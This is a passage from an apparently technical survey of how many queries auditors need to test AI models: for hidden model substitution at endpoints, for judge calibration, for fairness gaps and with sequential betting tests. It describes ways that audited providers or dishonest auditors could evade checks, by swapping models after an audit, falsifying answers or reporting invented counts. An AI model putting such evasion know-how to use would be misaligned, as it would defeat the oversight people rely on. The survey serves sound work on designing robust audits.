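| 1 | 12.2% | 35.8% |
| 10 | 5.8% | 10.8% |
| 100 | 5.1% | 6.5% |

Ten reference responses per query are enough to keep the average false-alarm rate close to 5%, but an auditor whose calibration set is unrepresentative by chance can still get a higher rate. Sending more queries with the same reference data raises the false-alarm rate, even though the data are sound.

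Bates and colleagues offer adjusted p-values that are valid for at least 90% of calibration sets. With 1,000 calibration points, the adjustment raises a p-value of 0.025 to about 0.038 and the smallest possible p-value from 0.001 to about 0.0046, so the auditor needs stronger evidence to reach the same verdict.

Requiring several tells instead of one also reduces the reference data needed. *Semi-supervised multiple testing* (2021) gives a rule of thumb for picking out unusual items by comparing them with N normal examples: N should be about n/α, or n/(αk) if the user can count on at least k real discoveries. By the same logic, an audit that requires several tells can allow for an occasional accidental one, so it doesn't have to show that tells almost never occur by accident.

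### Dividing 600 calls

Suppose an auditor can afford 600 calls in total, split between the genuine model and the endpoint at the same price per call. The provider sends 5% of requests to a substitute, and 80% of the substitute's replies are tells. None of the reference responses is a tell. Each row below uses the largest n that keeps the false alarm rate to 5%, even if the genuine model's tell rate is at the 95% upper confidence bound from the reference data.

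| Tells needed to fail the endpoint | Target queries | Reference responses | Power |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | 590 | 34% |
| 2 | 64 | 536 | 73% |
| 3 | 129 | 471 | 89% |
| 5 | 239 | 361 | 96% |
| 7 | 315 | 285 | 97% |
| 15 | 454 | 146 | 81% |

The any-tell rule needs the fewest queries, but it uses 98% of the budget for calibration and misses the dilution two times in three. Power is highest when the budget is split nearly evenly between calibration and queries. Beyond that point, extra queries reduce power because they leave less of the budget for calibration, so the auditor knows less about how often the genuine model produces tells and has to require more of them.

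If 3,000 clean reference responses are already available from earlier work and the audit is limited to 50 target queries, the any-tell rule has 87% power, while a rule that requires two tells has 60%. A very small query set is therefore worthwhile when the provider restricts calls or when many audits share the calibration. It is a poor use of money for a single audit that pays the same price for reference and target calls.

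These figures are calculated as if 80% of the substitute's replies were tells at every threshold, which favours the any-tell rule. The threshold may need to be stricter to keep 590 genuine replies below it than to keep 285 below it, and a stricter threshold would miss more of the substitute's replies.

### Labels for an automated judge

Reference data cost most when people have to label them, as they do to measure an AI judge's error rates. Let c be the share of violations that the judge flags, and w the share of clean responses that it flags by mistake. If the true violation rate is p, the judge flags a fraction g = cp + w(1 − p) of all responses, so

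p = (g − w)/(c − w).

Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, use this correction, which statisticians developed for medical screening, and estimate c and w from labelled examples. With N₁ labelled violations and N₀ labelled clean responses, the variance of the corrected rate is approximately

[g(1 − g)/n + p²c(1 − c)/N₁ + (1 − p)²w(1 − w)/N₀] / (c − w)².

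Only the first term shrinks as the judge grades more responses, so the total can't fall below the sum of the other two without more human labels. Dividing by (c − w)² magnifies every error when the judge is weak, which helps explain why *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) reports that small calibration sets often give the least stable results for weak judges.

In Lee and colleagues' simulations, the judge accepted 90% of correct answers and rejected 70% of incorrect ones. With 1,000 judged answers and 200 human labels, the corrected 95% intervals contained the true accuracy about 95% of the time, while the uncorrected ones almost always missed it. But at a true accuracy of 50%, the formula gives a corrected interval about 21 percentage points wide, and three quarters of the variance comes from the 200 human labels.

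The auditor could instead skip the judge and have people grade a random sample. If 10% of responses are violations, 200 human grades give a standard error of 2.1 percentage points. If the auditor uses those 200 grades to calibrate a judge that catches 90% of violations and wrongly flags 5% of clean responses, the standard error only falls to 1.9 points, even with unlimited judged responses. If the judge wrongly flags 10% of clean responses, the standard error is about 2.7 points, which is worse than using the human grades alone.

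Choi, Kuai and colleagues (2026), in *From Self-Confidence to Statistical Accuracy*, add the cost of running the judge. They write the variance as A/B + D/M, where B is the number of human labels, M is the number of judged responses, and A and D depend on the judge's error rates and the model's accuracy. The cheapest division satisfies

B/M = √(A × cost of a judgment / (D × cost of a label)).

For the better judge in the example, if a label costs 100 times as much as a judgment, the auditor should judge about 15 responses per label. Even then, direct grading is slightly cheaper. The judge saves money only when a label costs more than about 140 times as much as a judgment.

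Choi and colleagues tested 56 pairings of a model with a judge on MMLU-Pro, a set of multiple-choice questions. Only six would save human labels, even with unlimited judgments and the best possible mix of labelled examples. None would on MMMU-Pro, a similar benchmark with images. A judge could be accurate and still not save labels. Claude Sonnet 5 graded GPT-5.5's answers with 84% accuracy, but calibrating it would take four times as many human labels as grading the answers directly. GPT-5.5 was right about 81% of the time, so a judge that marked every answer correct would have been almost as accurate.

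Lee and colleagues compared seven judges on Chatbot Arena, where people vote on which of two models gave the better answer. They found that human grading alone was more precise than the corrected estimate for the same number of labels. On the AlpacaEval benchmark, GPT-4.1-mini was accurate enough to make the corrected estimate more precise.

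## Whether choosing each query in light of earlier answers lowers the number

In active auditing, the auditor chooses each query after seeing the answers to earlier ones. Most research on it concerns fairness audits, where the usual aim is to estimate the demographic parity gap. This is the share of group A that the model approves minus the share of group B:

μ(h) = P(h(x) = 1 | group A) − P(h(x) = 1 | group B),

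where h(x) = 1 means that model h approves person x. An auditor who draws people at random, half from each group, needs up to about 1,540 queries to estimate the gap to within five percentage points at 95% confidence, and about 9,600 for two points.

Now suppose the auditor knows that a lender approves everyone whose credit score reaches a single cut-off between 300 and 850. There are 551 candidate models. Asking about an applicant with a score of 575 rules out about half of them, and at most ten questions chosen this way identify the cut-off. The auditor can then calculate the gap from the two groups' scores without further queries.

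The candidates that agree with every answer so far form the version space. The auditor can stop narrowing it once the gaps of all remaining candidates, even if there are several, lie within four points of each other, because the midpoint of those gaps is then within two points of the true gap. The best queries are therefore those on which candidates with very different gaps disagree.

The saving depends on the assumption that the lender uses the same cut-off for both groups. If the lender used a higher cut-off for group B and the auditor asked only about applicants from group A, the ten answers would still fit a common cut-off, and the audit would miss the discrimination.

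### The number of queries when the model class is known

Yan and Zhang (2022), in *Active Fairness Auditing*, generalise this approach. Their auditor knows the class H from which the company chose its model, and knows the distribution of people in both groups, so only queries are scarce. The best deterministic strategy treats the audit as a game against an opponent who always gives the least helpful answer. The cost of a version space V is zero if its gaps differ by at most 2ε. Otherwise it is

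Cost(V) = 1 + minₓ maxᵧ Cost(V after the answer h(x) = y).

No deterministic audit can guarantee an error of at most ε with fewer than Cost(H) queries. However, under a standard assumption in complexity theory, no efficient algorithm can even approximate Cost(H). Yan and Zhang's practical algorithm instead guesses a model, sends queries that would determine the gap if the guess were right, and guesses again if an answer contradicts that model.

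For linear classifiers with normally distributed features, they show that the number of queries needed is of order min(d, 1/ε²), up to logarithmic factors, where d is the number of features. The active method finds where the model's decision boundary crosses each feature's axis by repeatedly halving an interval. Working through the steps of their algorithm gives these upper limits:

| Features | Largest error | Active queries | Random queries |
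|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 5 points | about 480 | about 1,540 |
| 10 | 2 points | about 520 | about 9,600 |
| 100 | 5 points | about 6,600 | about 1,540 |
| 100 | 2 points | about 7,000 | about 9,600 |

The active method needs almost no extra queries to reach greater precision, but it needs many more as the number of features grows. It would also be hard to use on a real system. With ten features, the search starts by asking about people more than 10,000 standard deviations from the average, and a company could easily recognise or reject such queries.

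For richer model classes, the advantage can disappear. The VC dimension of a class is the largest number of inputs that its models can label in every possible way. Yan and Zhang prove that when the VC dimension is well above 1/ε², which is only 2,500 for an error of two percentage points, there is some model and population for which choosing queries adaptively does little better than random sampling. This is a worst-case result, so adaptive querying can still help in easier cases.

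Yan and Zhang's experiments used logistic regression, a simple linear model, on two small datasets, with 20 to 120 queries. Usually, one of the two active methods had a lower average error than random sampling, but neither method was consistently better than the other.

### Auditing without a known class

Ajarra, Ghosh and Basu (2024), in *Active Fourier Auditor for Estimating Distributional Properties of ML Models*, don't assume that the auditor knows the model class. Their method relies on the fact that any classifier of yes/no features is a weighted sum of simple patterns:

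h(x) = Σ ĥ(S) ψ_S(x).

The sum covers every set S of features. If the features are independent, evenly split and coded as 1 or −1, then ψ_S is the product of the features in S. The weight ĥ(S) is the average of h(x)ψ_S(x). If h(x) is also coded as 1 or −1, the squares of all the weights add up to 1.

With 20 features there are over a million sets of features, but a few large weights may describe the model well. The auditor starts with all the sets in one bucket and splits it by whether a set contains the first feature. The auditor then uses queries to estimate the total squared weight in each half, discards any half below a threshold, and repeats the process on the remaining halves with the next feature. With a threshold of 0.05, at most 20 buckets can remain after each round, so 20 features require at most 800 estimates instead of a million.

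Choosing each query in light of earlier answers reduces the number of queries for some properties more than for others. The upper bound on the number of queries is of order 1/ε, multiplied by a factor that depends on the large weights, for estimating how often a small change to the input flips the prediction or how often similar people get different predictions. For the demographic parity gap, it is of order 1/ε², the same as for random sampling. Ajarra and colleagues prove a lower bound of order 1/ε² for this gap, so no choice of queries can improve on that rate in the worst case.

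In the experiments, the method had a lower error than random sampling for all nine combinations of dataset and model. On COMPAS, a dataset for predicting reoffending, its error for logistic regression was 0.6 points, compared with 7.7 for random sampling. But the same pair of figures appears for two other combinations, and another pair appears twice, which suggests a copying error.

The random baseline also seems flawed. In one robustness test with 1,000 samples, its error was 33 points, although sampling error should have been only about two. These results therefore don't show how many queries active selection saves.

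### Bounds from surrogate models

Nobody can list the candidate models for a commercial language model, so Bounded Active Fairness Auditing (BAFA), the method in *Audit Me If You Can*, uses smaller language models as surrogates. It measures the gap between two groups as the difference in their AUCs rather than in their approval rates. A group's AUC measures how well the target model ranks positive cases, such as toxic comments, above negative ones in that group.

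1. The auditor starts with a pool of texts whose correct labels and groups are known, and queries the target on one text for each combination of group and label.
2. The auditor trains two copies of BERT, a language model with 110 million parameters, to reproduce every score received so far to within 0.01. One copy is also trained to make the gap as large as possible, and the other to make it as small as possible.
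3. The two resulting gaps form an interval, and its midpoint is the estimate.
4. The auditor queries the 16 texts on which the two copies disagree most, giving extra weight to under-represented groups and labels, and returns to step 2.

The first test audited a toxicity classifier on about 50,000 online comments from the Civil Comments dataset. The researchers had deliberately biased the classifier, giving it a gap of about 0.14. In the second test, GPT-4.1-mini predicted occupations from 50,000 biographies in the Bias in Bios dataset. The gap between men and women was about 0.02 to 0.045.

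The researchers ran each method with 20 random seeds and recorded the number of queries at which the average error first fell below a target. The baseline was stratified sampling, which draws texts at random within each group or combination of group and label. A third method used the surrogates to estimate the gap but chose its queries by stratified sampling.

| Dataset and target error | Stratified sampling | Surrogates, stratified queries | Surrogates, active queries (BAFA) |
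|---|---|---|---|
| Civil Comments, 0.02 | 5,956 | 457 | 144 |
| Civil Comments, 0.05 | 452 | 137 | 80 |
| Bias in Bios, 0.02 | 1,748 | 512 | 340 |
| Bias in Bios, 0.05 | 212 | 210 | 148 |

BAFA's headline result is the 41-fold reduction in the first row. Most of it comes from the surrogates, which cut the number of queries 13-fold even when the auditor chose the queries at random. Active selection cut the number by a further factor of 3.2. In the other three rows, active selection cut it by a factor of 1.4 to 1.7.

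Choosing queries by a poor rule can be worse than choosing them at random. A method that favoured texts with borderline scores needed 8,436 queries in the first test and 5,396 in the second to reach an error of 0.02. An estimate based on such texts can be biased because they are unrepresentative.

The advantage also depends on how many queries the audit uses. With 100 queries on Bias in Bios, BAFA's average error was 0.098, compared with 0.058 for stratified sampling. With 1,000 queries, BAFA's error was 0.018 and stratified sampling's was 0.025. A simpler active method, which used text features but no surrogate bounds, did better than both, with an error of 0.043 at 100 queries and 0.012 at 1,000.

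### Whether the auditor can tell when to stop

The researchers could calculate these errors because they had scored the whole pool and so knew the true gap. A real auditor can't score the whole pool, so they wouldn't know that the error had fallen below 0.02 after 144 queries.

Individual audits can also have errors larger than the 0.02 average. On Civil Comments, the average error was still 0.020 after 250 queries and the median was 0.019, so about half of the audits were off by at least 0.019.

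The 0.05 target is too loose to be very informative on Bias in Bios. The true gap was at most about 0.045, so an auditor who sent no queries and reported a gap of zero would have met the target.

A real auditor would have to rely on BAFA's own interval. The disagreement-based version's interval contained the true gap in 95.4% of rounds on Civil Comments, but in only 33.3% on Bias in Bios. Its misses were usually small, and the average distance over all rounds was about 0.01. But with a true gap of 0.02 to 0.045, an error of that size could change the verdict.

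The interval can fail if BERT cannot closely match GPT-4.1-mini's scores. Even if it can, training may not find the largest and smallest gaps that fit the answers. *Audit Me If You Can* therefore describes the interval as a practical guide rather than a guarantee when the surrogate and target have different designs.

BAFA's algorithm includes a rule to stop when half the interval's width is at most ε, but the experiments did not use it. In tuning runs, the disagreement-based version ended with an average width of 0.16 to 0.18, far too wide to stop at ε = 0.02. In one setting, another version that also used Bayesian optimisation to explore different kinds of text ended with an average width of 0.009 and an average error of 0.022. The rule would typically have stopped that audit with the true gap outside the interval.

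An independent random sample could check the estimate, but checking it to within 0.02 would take about as many queries as the auditor hoped to save. BAFA also needs correct labels for its pool. At the reported speeds, each audit takes about 1.6 hours on one graphics processor to reach an error of 0.02, which is a small burden if the provider limits calls or charges a lot for them.

### When the company changes the model after the audit

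A company could show the auditor a fair model and replace it after the audit. The new model would have to give the same answers to the audit's queries, because the auditor can send them again, but it could differ on any other decision. Yan and Zhang call an audit manipulation-proof if every model in the final version space has a gap within ε of the estimate. Their active strategies give this guarantee because they keep querying until the gaps of the remaining models are close together.

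Random sampling may leave a company able to change the gap between groups substantially without contradicting its answers to the auditor. Suppose a company has 500 applicants from each group and approves 400 from group A and 300 from group B, a gap of 20 points. *Fairness Auditing* (2026) analyzes a similar setting and counts the people whose decisions would widen the gap if the company changed them. Here they are the 100 rejected applicants from group A and the 300 approved applicants from group B. If an auditor has checked a tenth of the approved and a tenth of the rejected applicants in each group, 360 of these 400 decisions remain unchecked. By changing all 360, the company could raise the gap to 92 points without contradicting any answer. By changing the other unchecked decisions instead, it could move the gap to −88 points.

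Godinot, Le Merrer and colleagues (2024), in *Under manipulations, are some AI models harder to audit?*, prove that active selection can't prevent this if the company's models can fit any set of decisions. The range of possible gaps is then

2 − (share of group A queried + share of group B queried).

In the example, the range is 1.8 wide, or 180 points. The formula doesn't include the answers, so the auditor can't use them to choose better queries. To keep the range within four points, the auditor must query 98% of each group. When one group is smaller, the ​split of queries between the groups affects the range, but the auditor can choose that split before sending any queries.

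Godinot and colleagues also studied simple models that memorise a limited number of approvals and reject everyone else. With 1,000 people and a capacity of 500 approvals, even the best 300 queries left a range of about 100 points. With 100 queries and a capacity of more than 700 approvals, the best choice of queries was no better than a random one. At smaller capacities, well-chosen queries did better than random ones.

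They then trained four types of model with 500 settings on three datasets, and queried a random tenth of each dataset. Simple linear models allowed little manipulation on the two larger datasets. The possible range grew with the model's ability to fit arbitrary labels, and for the most flexible models it came close to the maximum on two datasets.

Godinot and colleagues conclude that large models in production "are not auditable more efficiently than by random sampling", but for models that fit some data perfectly and still generalise well, they prove only a minimum range that applies to every audit. One audit can still leave a much smaller range than another without going below that minimum. The theorem also concerns changes made after the audit, so it doesn't rule out BAFA's more efficient estimates of a model that stays the same. Those estimates don't protect against a company that later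 changes individual decisions.

### Allowing legitimate updates

A manipulation-proof audit also restricts honest companies. Ajarra and Basu (2026), in *Auditing Fairness under Model Updates*, argue that Yan and Zhang's query set is about as large as the one needed to reconstruct the model. A company that must keep all those answers unchanged can hardly improve its model.

In the alternative approach, the company tells the auditor which class of models it plans to use next. The auditor takes a random sample of the current model's answers and looks for models in the new class with the same gap. A weak audit finds one such model, and a strong audit finds them all. Both are possible for any finite class, but even a weak audit is impossible for some classes of unlimited complexity. The auditor doesn't choose queries adaptively. The approach allows updates by changing what the auditor certifies,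 though the company must still adopt a model that the auditor has approved.

A second paper by the same researchers, *Efficient Active Auditing of Multi-Group Fairness with Bias Probes* (Ajarra and Basu, 2026), does use active selection. The auditor submits one person from each group, and the company returns only the differences between their outcomes. The auditor submits a combination of people only if the remaining candidates disagree about it. The auditor can then estimate the gap without seeing each person's result, which makes the model harder to copy.

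The number of queries needed depends partly on the star number of the class. This is the size of the largest set of queries for which some candidate model has, for each query, a rival that differs from it on that query and on none of the others. If that candidate is the true model, each answer eliminates only one rival, so the auditor has to send every query in the set. The star number is two for a single credit-score cut-off. If the star number is infinite, the bound is no better than for random selection, and the number of queries grows in proportion to 1/ε and to a measure of the class's complexity.

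Ajarra and Basu also allow for a company that falsifies some answers to hide the gap. The auditor replaces each query with several similar ones and takes the most common answer. Suppose the company falsifies each answer with a probability of at most 10%, and similar queries have the same honest answer 95% of the time. For an audit of 100 queries with a 5% chance of failure, their formula requires 33 similar queries for each original one, or 3,300 in total. If the company falsifies up to 30% of answers, the total is about 15,300. The method fails if the company recognises a group of similar queries and falsifies most of the answers.

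### When adaptive selection helps

Adaptive selection saves queries when the answer to one query helps predict the answers to many others. This is true of a simple model whose form the auditor knows, where ten queries can replace thousands. With a large language model, the auditor has to rely on a surrogate to make those predictions. BAFA's results suggest that a surrogate can work well, but that the auditor may not be able to tell when it has failed.

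Choosing each query in light of earlier answers doesn't help an auditor find responses from a substitute model if the provider chooses at random which requests to send to it, because the auditor can't predict from those answers which request will go to the substitute next. The auditor can still use them to learn which prompts best distinguish the two models.

Saving queries also matters less when the verdict doesn't require a precise estimate. If a rule allowed a gap of 0.05, the biased classifier in the Civil Comments test would exceed it by 0.09. Stratified sampling reached an average error of 0.05 with 452 queries, which would often be accurate enough to detect the violation. An auditor who can make that many queries has little reason to rely on a surrogate. With only 100 or 200 queries, active selection may be the only way to get a useful estimate, but a finding of compliance would depend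 on how closely the surrogate matches the target.

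## Whether the number of queries should be fixed in advance

The planning formulas give the number of queries needed to detect a violation of known size, but an auditor rarely knows the size beforehand. An auditor who instead keeps sending queries until the result is significant will get too many false alarms.

Suppose an auditor plans 500 queries, runs a two-sided 5% test after every 100, and stops at the first significant result. If the null hypothesis is true, each test has a 5% chance of a false alarm, and the chance of at least one false alarm across all five is about 14%. It would be 23% if the tests were independent, but they share much of their data. *Sequential Auditing for f-Differential Privacy* simulated an analyst who keeps retesting, and found a false-alarm rate of about 24% by 200 data points. About 20 equally spaced tests would produce that rate, while testing after every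 point would produce a rate of about 42%. With no limit on the number of tests, the rate approaches 100%.

An auditor who decides in advance to check the results exactly five times can keep the overall false-positive rate at 5% by using a significance threshold of about 1.6% at each check. An audit that runs to the last check then needs about 20% more queries than a single test with the same 90% power.

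### Testing by betting

Richter and colleagues test for changes in behaviour with a betting test, which lets the auditor check the result after every response, however many there are. The auditor starts with an imaginary wealth of 1, multiplies it by the payoff of a bet after each response, and rejects the null hypothesis as soon as the wealth reaches 1/α, or 20 for α = 0.05. The test is valid for any bet that the auditor chooses using only earlier responses, provided that its payoff averages at most 1 if the null hypothesis is true.

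Take the earlier rule that allows violations in 10% of responses. Let x be 1 for a violation and 0 for a clean response, and let the payoff be 1 + λ(x − 0.1), where λ is the size of the bet. With λ = 10/9, a violation doubles the wealth and a clean response multiplies it by 8/9. For a model exactly at the limit, the average payoff is 0.1 × 2 + 0.9 × 8/9 = 1, so the game is fair. One audit might go like this:

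| Responses so far | Violations so far | Wealth |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 3 | 3.5 |
| 20 | 5 | 5.5 |
| 29 | 8 | 21.6 |

The auditor fails the model at query 29. By Ville's inequality, the probability under the null that the wealth *ever* reaches 1/α is at most α. For α = 0.05, the threshold is 20. If more than 5% of audits of a compliant model reached 20, stopping each of those audits at that point would make the average wealth across all audits exceed 0.05 × 20 = 1. This is impossible because the average wealth in a fair game cannot exceed its starting value of 1.

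The betting test takes a little over 70 queries on average against a model with a 20% violation rate, and about 11 against a model that breaks the rule in half of its responses. The fixed-size test for the 20% model takes 112 queries in every audit. If the auditor caps the betting test at 112 queries, its average falls to about 60, but it catches the 20% model in only 82% of audits, compared with 88% for the fixed-size test. The betting test has less power because it allows the auditor to stop at any time.

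The audit is usually shorter only for non-compliant models, because the wealth seldom reaches 20 when a model is compliant and the audit then runs until the query budget is used up. To clear a model early, the auditor needs a second bet, against the hypothesis that the model is non-compliant.

A fixed bet can also be wrong for the violation at hand. With λ = 10/9, the wealth tends to shrink unless the true rate is above about 14.5%, so a model at 12% would probably pass however many queries the auditor sent. Chugg, Cortes-Gomez and colleagues (2023), in *Auditing Fairness by Betting*, therefore adjust λ after every step. Their auditor takes one decision from each of two groups at a time and bets on the difference. If the true gap is Δ, the expected number of steps is at most of order

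(1/Δ²) log(1/(Δ²α)).

Apart from the logarithm, this is the familiar rule that halving the gap Δ quadruples the number of queries, but the auditor does not need to know Δ.

Chugg and colleagues compared the betting test with permutation tests on credit, census and insurance data. Repeating the permutation test on each new batch without a correction raised the false-alarm rate far above its target. Halving the significance cut-off for each new batch solved this problem when conditions were stable, but made the test slow. The betting test kept false alarms within the target rate and almost always stopped soonest for a given false-alarm rate.

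If the budget runs out first, the auditor can make one last check by drawing a random number U between 0 and 1 and rejecting the null if the wealth is at least U/α. At α = 0.05, a model with a final wealth of 8 would fail with a probability of 40%. This check adds power without breaking the guarantee, but a company whose model failed on a random draw would have reason to object.

Chugg and colleagues allow for a tolerated difference by subtracting it from the observed difference inside the bet. The test by Richter and colleagues would probably fail in the earlier example, where the violation rates are 50% and 40% and the tolerance is 0.02. With the subtraction, the wealth can grow by about 0.6% per prompt in that example, and a one-directional test would detect the gap after roughly 460 prompts.

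### How many queries early stopping saves

Pitsiorlas, Sourla and Kountouris (2026), in *Sequential Fairness Auditing with Limited Output Access*, used a related test that can stop with either verdict. After each query, it compares how well the answers fit a gap above the tolerance with how well they fit a gap within it. They audited models that predict high earners, with a tolerated gap of five percentage points between men and women. These are the results for one model on each of two datasets, Adult and ACS, over 20 runs:

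| Rate compared | True gap in points | Average queries, sequential | Correct | Queries, fixed | Correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Predicted high earners, Adult | 17.2 | 191 | 100% | 4,000 | 100% |
| Predicted high earners, ACS | 9.2 | 2,349 | 75% | 4,000 | 100% |
| Actual high earners identified, ACS | 2.0 | 2,711 | 70% | 4,000 | 95% |
| Actual high earners identified, Adult | 7.5 | 2,751 | 20% | 3,362 | 100% |

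The 20-fold saving in the first row is partly due to the baseline of 4,000 queries, which is more than an auditor who expected a 17-point gap would plan. By the formula for fairness audits, about 710 queries would give 90% power to detect that gap, even if the decisions were as variable as possible. The saving from not having to guess the gap is therefore about fourfold or less.

The last row makes the sequential test look worse than it is. The fixed audit's 3,362 queries covered every actual high earner in the pool, so its verdict could not be wrong about that pool. The sequential test treats even a complete pool as a sample from a larger population, and it ended without a verdict in the other 80% of runs. It rarely gave a wrong verdict in any setting, but its stopping limits have no exact guarantee on false alarms.

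Audits of differential privacy, a guarantee that adding or removing one person's record barely changes what a program outputs, report larger reductions in sample size. In *Sequentially Auditing Differential Privacy*, González, Dulce Rubio and colleagues (2025) ran a betting test on four faulty programs. Under a strict privacy setting, it caught three of them in every run, after 192 to 331 samples on average, and the fourth in 85% of runs. An earlier fixed-size test had missed two of the four with 500,000 samples. Most of that difference must come from the tighter mathematical bound that González and colleagues derived, not from early stopping, because a test that stops early uses no information that a full sample lacks. Under a looser privacy setting, their test caught the fourth program in only 5% of runs.

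*Sequential Auditing for f-Differential Privacy* used a different statistic on two of the same programs and needed about 61 and 81 samples, compared with 264 and 331 for González and colleagues. It also audited a training run with 10,000 planted test items. The audit detected a moderate violation after scoring fewer than 3,000 of them on average, and a large one after a few hundred.

For language-model endpoints, Zhang, Zhang and Qin tried a betting test on IRIS's random strings, with 30% of requests sent to a substitute model and a limit of 200 queries. The test stopped after about 28 queries on average when the substitute was a different size of model from the same family, and after about 68 when it was an unrelated model. It detected both kinds of substitute in more than 99% of runs, and wrongly flagged endpoints with no substitution in 0.45% of runs. When the substitute answered every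 request, the averages were about 8 and 17 queries.

Betting also works when labels are the main expense. *Optimal Labelling Designs for Sequential Decisions on Language Model Updates (2026)* applies it to human labels combined with predictions. The auditor can make some prompts more likely to be labelled than others, as long as the calculation corrects for that choice.

Researchers disagree about how much power a test must lose if the auditor can stop early. *Predicting fixed-sample test decisions enables anytime-valid inference (2026)* argues that betting tests often lose substantial power when the sample has a fixed maximum. *Learning to Bet for Horizon-Aware Anytime-Valid Testing (2026)* cites a result by Koning and Van Meer (2026) that converts some fixed-size tests, without losing power, into tests an auditor can monitor continuously. In a simple case, the auditor stops once the planned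 test's verdict is certain. The 112-query test fails a model with at least 18 violations, so the auditor can stop at the eighteenth. Against a model that violates 20% of the time, this takes about 89 queries on average and keeps the full 88% power, while the betting test saves more queries but misses more violators.

### Using a pilot to set the number

IRIS's main method fixes the number of queries in advance, but bases it on a pilot. For substitution, the steps are:

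1. The auditor groups the labelled replies already collected for the classifier into batches of one to four and measures the ranking error at each size.
2. The auditor fits a straight line to the logarithm of the error, log(error) ≈ a − I·n, where I is the rate at which the error falls.
3. The auditor solves for the n that brings the error down to a target δ, which is n = (a − log δ)/I, and freezes it before querying the suspect endpoint.

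Fixing the number of queries, n, in advance prevents the suspect endpoint's replies from influencing it, so an ordinary fixed-size test remains valid. A client can also learn the price of the audit and dispute its design before it starts.

Zhang, Zhang and Qin tested pilot-based allocation of queries on 30 pairs of Qwen3 models, with a target AUC of 0.99. On the prompt asking for a single random digit, it met the target for 87% of pairs (26), compared with 73% (22) for a fixed number of queries. Both methods averaged about nine queries per pair. Allocation based on perfect knowledge of each pair's difficulty would have reached 90%. On the prompt asking for a number from 1 to 100, the pilot-based method led by only 80% to 77%, and on easy prompts it had no advantage. Both methods drew on a shared pool of queries, and the pilot-based method moved queries from easy pairs to hard ones, which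 an auditor with only one endpoint to check cannot do.

A small pilot tends to underestimate the number of queries needed because the error falls faster over the first few calls than later. If scores are normally distributed with equal variance, the ranking error after n calls is Φ(−d√n), where d measures how far apart the two models are. On a logarithmic scale, this curve flattens slightly as n grows. Suppose the error is 20% after one call and therefore 4.6% after four. A straight line fitted to the first four points on that scale predicts that 12 calls will bring the error down to 0.1%, but it actually takes 14. Noise can also make the estimate too low, since even an unbiased estimate of the rate I would be too high about half the time, and too high a rate gives too few queries.

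IRIS therefore uses a cautious lower bound on I and an upper bound on a. In tests on the Qwen3 models, this helped, but not enough for the stricter target:

| Rule for setting n | Average n, target AUC 0.95 | Pairs on target | Average n, target AUC 0.99 | Pairs on target |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pilot estimate | 5.5 | 81% | 8.4 | 68% |
| Cautious bounds | 6.6 | 88% | 10.0 | 72% |
| Twice the pilot estimate | 8.4 | 91% | 12.4 | 77% |

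An auditor can combine the two approaches by using the pilot's n as the upper limit for a betting test.

### Dividing the queries into rounds

How an auditor divides the queries can matter even when the total is fixed. *Robust Decentralized Fairness Auditing* (Biswas, Garcia Bourrée and colleagues, 2026) considers several auditors, such as hospitals, who each query a model with private records and share only counts of decisions by group. If they exchange counts once, dishonest participants can easily hide a violation. In one simulation with 20 honest auditors, two dishonest ones made a true gap of 23 points appear to be within the tolerated five. Their invented counts looked plausible because honest participants with unusual records also report unusual counts.

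The proposed defence spreads the audit over as many as 150 rounds, with 300 queries per participant in each, and compares each participant's new counts with their earlier ones. A report that is S standard deviations from what the earlier reports predict gets a weight of 1/(1 + S)², with S capped at 8. If a participant first reports a 50% approval rate and then claims that all 150 people in one group were approved, the new report is about 12 standard deviations out, so the cap applies and its weight is 1/81.

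This defence is weaker when there are very few rounds, because the first report has nothing to be compared with and gets full weight. With two equal rounds, half of a dishonest participant's invented queries go unchecked, compared with less than 1% with 150 rounds.

In simulations with 20 honest and 1 to 19 dishonest participants, the unfair models passed 97% of audits without the defence and 3% with it. But the simulated attackers kept changing their counts to cancel out the honest participants' counts. A participant who reported the same invented, skewed counts in every round would pass the check, but could not adapt them.

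### When an audit stops without a finding

An audit may end early because the money runs out or the provider blocks the account. "No violation found" then means little unless the auditor also reports the smallest violation the audit could have detected at a stated statistical power.

Suppose an auditor plans 857 queries to detect a five-point difference with 90% power, but the provider cuts off access after 214. With 214 queries, the audit has 90% power only for differences of at least ten points, and it would miss a five-point violation 57% of the time. If the auditor doesn't report this loss of power, a reader could take a result that finds no violation as evidence against a five-point violation, and a provider could get a favorable report by limiting calls.

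The auditor has to calculate the test's power for the stopping rule actually used. The betting test in the example above, stopped after 50 queries, would have detected a model with a 30% violation rate more than 90% of the time, but a model with a 20% rate only 47% of the time. The calculation should not assume that the true difference equals the one observed in the audit, because power calculated that way only restates the p-value.

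Auditors can also report which violation rates they have ruled out. González and colleagues run a separate bet for each of several privacy levels and report the levels that are not ruled out. The same approach works for violation rates. To test whether the rate is at least p, the auditor bets everything on each response being clean. Each clean response multiplies the wealth by 1/(1 − p), and the first violation reduces it to zero. After n clean responses, the wealth is 1/(1 − p)ⁿ, which reaches 20 when (1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05. This is the equation behind the rule of three, so an auditor who stops after 50 clean responses can report an upper limit of about 6%, even without having planned to stop there.
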